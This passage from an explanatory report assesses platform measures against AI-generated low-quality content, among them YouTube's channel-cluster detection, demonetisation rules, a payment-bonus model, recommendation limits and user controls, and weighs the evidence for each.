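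Mathur, Liu and colleagues explain in the full paper how the system links accounts. It starts with technical traces and behaviour that accounts share, such as upload timing. A language model then checks a summary of each channel's videos for repeated storylines and for posting faster than a person could manage. The system acts automatically on very high scores, and people review the unclear cases. This could catch a producer who spreads 1,000 videos over 100 accounts, because no two videos need to be identical and no single account needs to post unusually often.

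It is harder to say how well the system works, because Google has published different versions of the abstract. In one version, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) make more modest claims about removals.

| | Version with Orten | Version without Orten |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the system | "deployed at a major Online Video Platform" | "designed for online video platforms" |
| What it does with clusters | Identifies and terminates them | Identifies and triages them |
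| Channels closed | 130,000 in six months | No figure |
| Innocent channels wrongly flagged | No figure | Below 0.05%, in a test on 16,250 candidates a week |
| Review time saved | About 83 hours, over an unstated period | Over 1,100 hours a week |

Even if the 83 hours are a weekly saving, the other version's figure is 13 times as large. The full paper's abstract also uses the word "designed" and mentions successful terminations without giving a number. Google may have replaced operational figures with test results to avoid revealing details of its enforcement, or the versions may describe the system at different stages. Google probably closed a very large number of channels, but these papers don't establish how many closures were correct or how much spam remained.

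The full paper's accuracy figures cover only the language model's part. When the model automatically judged sexual AI material to break the rules, it was right 95% of the time, but it caught only 68% of violations. It was less reliable at clearing channels suspected of shocking or gory videos, a child-safety category, where about 28% of its approvals were wrong.

If 5% of the 130,000 closures were mistakes, 6,500 channels would have been closed wrongly. Mathur and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned, which would be fewer than 1,300 if the figure covers all the closures. The number of mistakes could be higher, because the owner of a small channel may not bother to appeal. The requirement to find a cluster should protect people who experiment with AI on a single channel, but it offers less protection to a family or small business that runs several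 channels from one office.

The system's targets include impersonation, gore and scams, so it doesn't test whether removal can deal with slop that is merely tedious. SAFE, a later Google system that Mathur, Zhao and colleagues describe in *The Synthetic Gap*, comes closer to testing this. In SAFE, one AI agent coordinates three others that examine a cluster's content, behaviour and connections. They might detect that every channel in the cluster uploads within the same five seconds. SAFE also looks for material that violates the "spirit" of a policy without breaking its wording. That could help against producers who stay just inside the rules, but honest creators would find it hard to know what to avoid.

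The SAFE paper gives no test results. Its abstract says early deployment has sped up investigations, but its evaluation section only lists measures that the team "will use", such as how often SAFE agrees with a human analyst. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, dates the file to May 2026 and notes that the paper never mentions Google Search, although some coverage linked SAFE to a search spam update in September.

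Constantin reports that some "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but narrate or edit without appearing on camera, say YouTube's campaign has hurt them too because its recommendations now favour visible hosts. Their complaints don't show how often this happens, since any creator who loses views has reason to blame the algorithm. But a visible host would be a poor sign of human work, and a preference for faces would have helped the ghost-creator network, which hired presenters.

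### Ending or redirecting pay

Demonetisation ends payments for a post or channel but leaves it online, so it is less severe than removal but still reduces the incentive to make more. A producer who spends $7.50 on each clip and earns $1,000 from each hit needs one hit in every 133 clips to break even. If the platform stops paying half of such channels before their hits earn anything, the producer needs one hit in every 67. Someone who gets one hit in every 100 clips would then lose an average of $250 per 100 clips instead of making $250.

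In July 2026, YouTube set out its rules on when channels can lose their pay for uploading videos in bulk. The rules cover repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). They apply to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators.

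The News International's *YouTube cracks down on low-effort content with new monetization rules* (2026) called YouTube's new monetization rules a major shift, but Southern's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026) reported that YouTube said it was only clarifying existing rules. If YouTube is right, any effect would have to come from stricter enforcement or from producers understanding the rules better.

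Pal (2026) points out in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* that the rules target content farming and do not ban AI. This is a sensible distinction. Mark Lawrence I Garilao can keep earning from his kitten cartoons if YouTube considers them original enough, while someone who writes formulaic videos by hand can lose pay. But the rules also cover "unsatisfying or off-putting content", and The News International notes that this introduces subjective judgement. A creator who depends on the income can't check in advance whether a reviewer will find a video off-putting.

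X has also limited pay for AI-generated deepfakes, according to Hutchinson. Neither company seems to have published figures showing whether viewers saw less of the targeted material afterwards. Demonetisation can't affect income from other sources. The New Zealander who sold liver supplements on TikTok earned commission on sales, and many producers earn part of their income by selling courses. Political operations may not need their videos to make money.

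Platforms can also use payments to encourage better work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, by the economist Wee Chaimanowong, proposes that the platform pay a flat bonus for each piece whose ordinary revenue passes a threshold. The bonus doesn't depend on how the creator made the piece, so the platform doesn't need an AI detector.

In Chaimanowong's model, people want different versions of the same thing, such as pictures of various breeds of dog playing with a tennis ball. Each creator makes at most one piece. Making it by hand costs money, but it will match the creator's own taste. AI costs nothing but gives a random picture from what the model tends to produce. Creators know roughly what each choice will earn. In the simulations, a piece earns

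creator's share of revenue × √(demand ÷ supply)

where demand and supply are the numbers of viewers and pieces for that taste. If AI produces mostly golden retrievers, it floods that part of the market, and each retriever picture earns little. Few people may want pictures of an obscure breed, but if there are even fewer pictures, each one earns more. The bonus therefore goes mainly to work that the AI model rarely produces. An AI picture that happens to fill the same gap gets the bonus too.

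In one simulation, the creator's share was 0.10 and the threshold for a bonus was 0.110, so a piece qualified only if demand for its type exceeded supply by at least 21%. The bonus was 0.150, more than the piece would ordinarily earn. Nearly all creators used AI when there was no bonus, but many worked by hand when it was offered, and the platform's profit per viewer rose by 3%, from 0.781 to 0.806. Lowering the threshold to 0.105 raised both revenue and bonus payments, and profit fell to 0.789.

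Bonuses helped more when each new AI model learned from the previous round's output. Viewers' tastes formed two peaks, but after ten rounds without a bonus, most of the content lay between them, where few people wanted it. The best bonus scheme Chaimanowong tried kept content close to what viewers wanted and raised total profit over the ten rounds by 8%.

Real platforms might gain less, because the simulations let the platform keep 90% of revenue, whereas the paper puts the usual share at 30% to 45%. Chaimanowong also proves that, under certain conditions, no other payment scheme would earn the platform more. With the simulations' other settings, the proof requires the platform to keep no more than two-thirds of revenue, so it doesn't cover the 90% case. The bonus can also stop raising profit as AI improves. In a simpler example, AI served half of all tastes poorly, making pictures for them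 at only 20% to 40% of the rate that demand called for. A bonus raised profit at 20% and 30%, but at 40% the platform did best by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI.

The model leaves out much of what makes slop profitable. In the model, each creator makes only one piece, so nobody can post 1,000 videos and wait for a hit. Creators also can't copy a successful formula, and revenue always reflects genuine enjoyment. On a real platform, a fake report of a coup, an image of Jesus made of shrimps or a song with faked plays could easily pass a revenue threshold and earn the bonus. The bonus would also make hits more valuable, whereas demonetisation is meant to make them less valuable. The scheme might suit a picture library where customers pay for exactly what they want, but it would be risky in a feed where creators earn money from attention.

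Spotify already uses a simpler threshold. Since 2024 it has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. This removes the tiny payments that someone could collect from a huge number of unpopular tracks, without increasing the reward for a hit. Fraudsters can respond by concentrating fake plays on fewer tracks, but this may make the fake plays easier to notice. Musicians with very small audiences also lose what little their recordings earned.

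### Changing what feeds recommend

A platform can also leave posts online, and even keep paying for them, but show them to fewer people. This directly reduces their relative reach. Snapchat, for example, plans to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos.

How much limits on recommendation help depends on how many AI posts the platform can identify. Suppose all views come from recommendations, and the platform stops recommending every AI post it finds. If it finds a third of them, a kind of post with 1.4 times the ordinary reach, like the misleading AI posts on X, would fall to about 0.93 times on average and become less common. Producers most want to copy the kinds with much greater reach, and these are harder to stop. A kind with five times the ordinary reach would fall only to 3.3 times and keep spreading, and the platform would have to find more than 80% of those posts to stop their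 growth.

Producers would also adapt to a rule against "wholly" AI-generated videos, which gives them a reason to add a human voice or a few seconds of real footage. Like an AI label, the rule would not distinguish harmless cartoons from fake news reports. Hutchinson expects some platform to ban AI-generated content completely. A ban would hurt honest AI creators more and would rely on the same detection.

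Deezer doesn't recommend the AI tracks it detects, and this hasn't discouraged uploads. The policy may have kept listening to these tracks low, but Deezer hasn't published a comparison with listeners who still get them as recommendations.

Other platforms leave the choice to users. Pinterest lets people limit AI-generated material in their feeds, and TikTok added a similar setting in November 2025. These controls barely affect people who enjoy AI videos, but they may not change much overall. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use controls over ranking, though the choices of those who do are a good guide to quality. If 5% of users turned on a setting that removed 80% of AI posts from their feeds, total views of AI posts would fall by about 4%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since people who dislike AI posts already react to them less.

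LinkedIn lets users report AI slop in comments, and YouTube has tested a survey that asks viewers to rate slop on a five-point scale. Constantin says creators doubt the ratings will be accurate and suspect that Google might use them to train its own video models. Viewers may also mark down an unfamiliar style or a faceless narrator. Still, a survey records whether people thought a video was worthless, which view counts and comments can't show. The answers would be more useful as one of several signals than as grounds for punishing a particular channel.

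Researchers have tested some alternatives to pure engagement ranking. Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and published it in *Science* in 2025. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small, but the experiment was randomised, used real feeds and didn't need X's cooperation.

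The experiment shows that a ranking can reduce one kind of harmful post without hiding everything popular. It didn't separate AI-made posts from human ones, and its ten days were too short for producers to change what they make. Ignoring engagement altogether can backfire. Facebook users given a chronological feed saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

In the most direct test on AI material, a platform showed infrequent users fewer posts from unpopular accounts that posted AI material excessively. The number of views from those users rose slightly, so the platform could limit this material without losing their attention. But the platform didn't ask them whether they liked their feeds more.

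### Counting removals and measuring feeds

The evidence is strongest for changes to recommendations, because researchers and platforms have compared randomly chosen groups of users. For limits on volume and pay, most of the evidence is about what the platform did, not what viewers then saw.

| Measure | Best evidence | Did anyone measure a change for users? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
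| Recommendation | Randomised tests on X and another platform | Yes, but only one test targeted AI posts | Honest AI creators, if the rule depends on origin |
| Removal | 130,000 channels closed; 75 million tracks removed | No | Owners of wrongly closed accounts |
| Volume caps | arXiv's first month | Only total submissions, which rose | Prolific people who work alone |
| Pay | YouTube's rules; Chaimanowong's simulations | No | Creators whose work reviewers misjudge |

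Removal comes second because a closed channel can't get any more views, whereas a capped or unpaid one can. But closures may not reduce total views of slop for long. Chan, for example, had a large network again within months of losing most of his channels. If a platform closed 5,000 channels a week and their operators opened 5,000 equally successful ones, it would remove 130,000 channels every six months, but viewers would see as much slop as before. The number of removals can also rise because the platform has more spam to remove.

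The proceedings of a March 2026 meeting, published by the Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, still treat which measures work as a question for research. Platforms could answer much of it with data they already have. A platform could draw a random sample of views each week, have people judge the posts without knowing how popular they were, and publish the share that was deceptive or worthless. To test a new pay rule or cap, it could first apply the rule in a few randomly chosen languages or countries, since producers mostly copy others in the same language or country, and compare what viewers saw there and elsewhere over the following months. That would show whether producers gave up, moved elsewhere or found a way around the rule.
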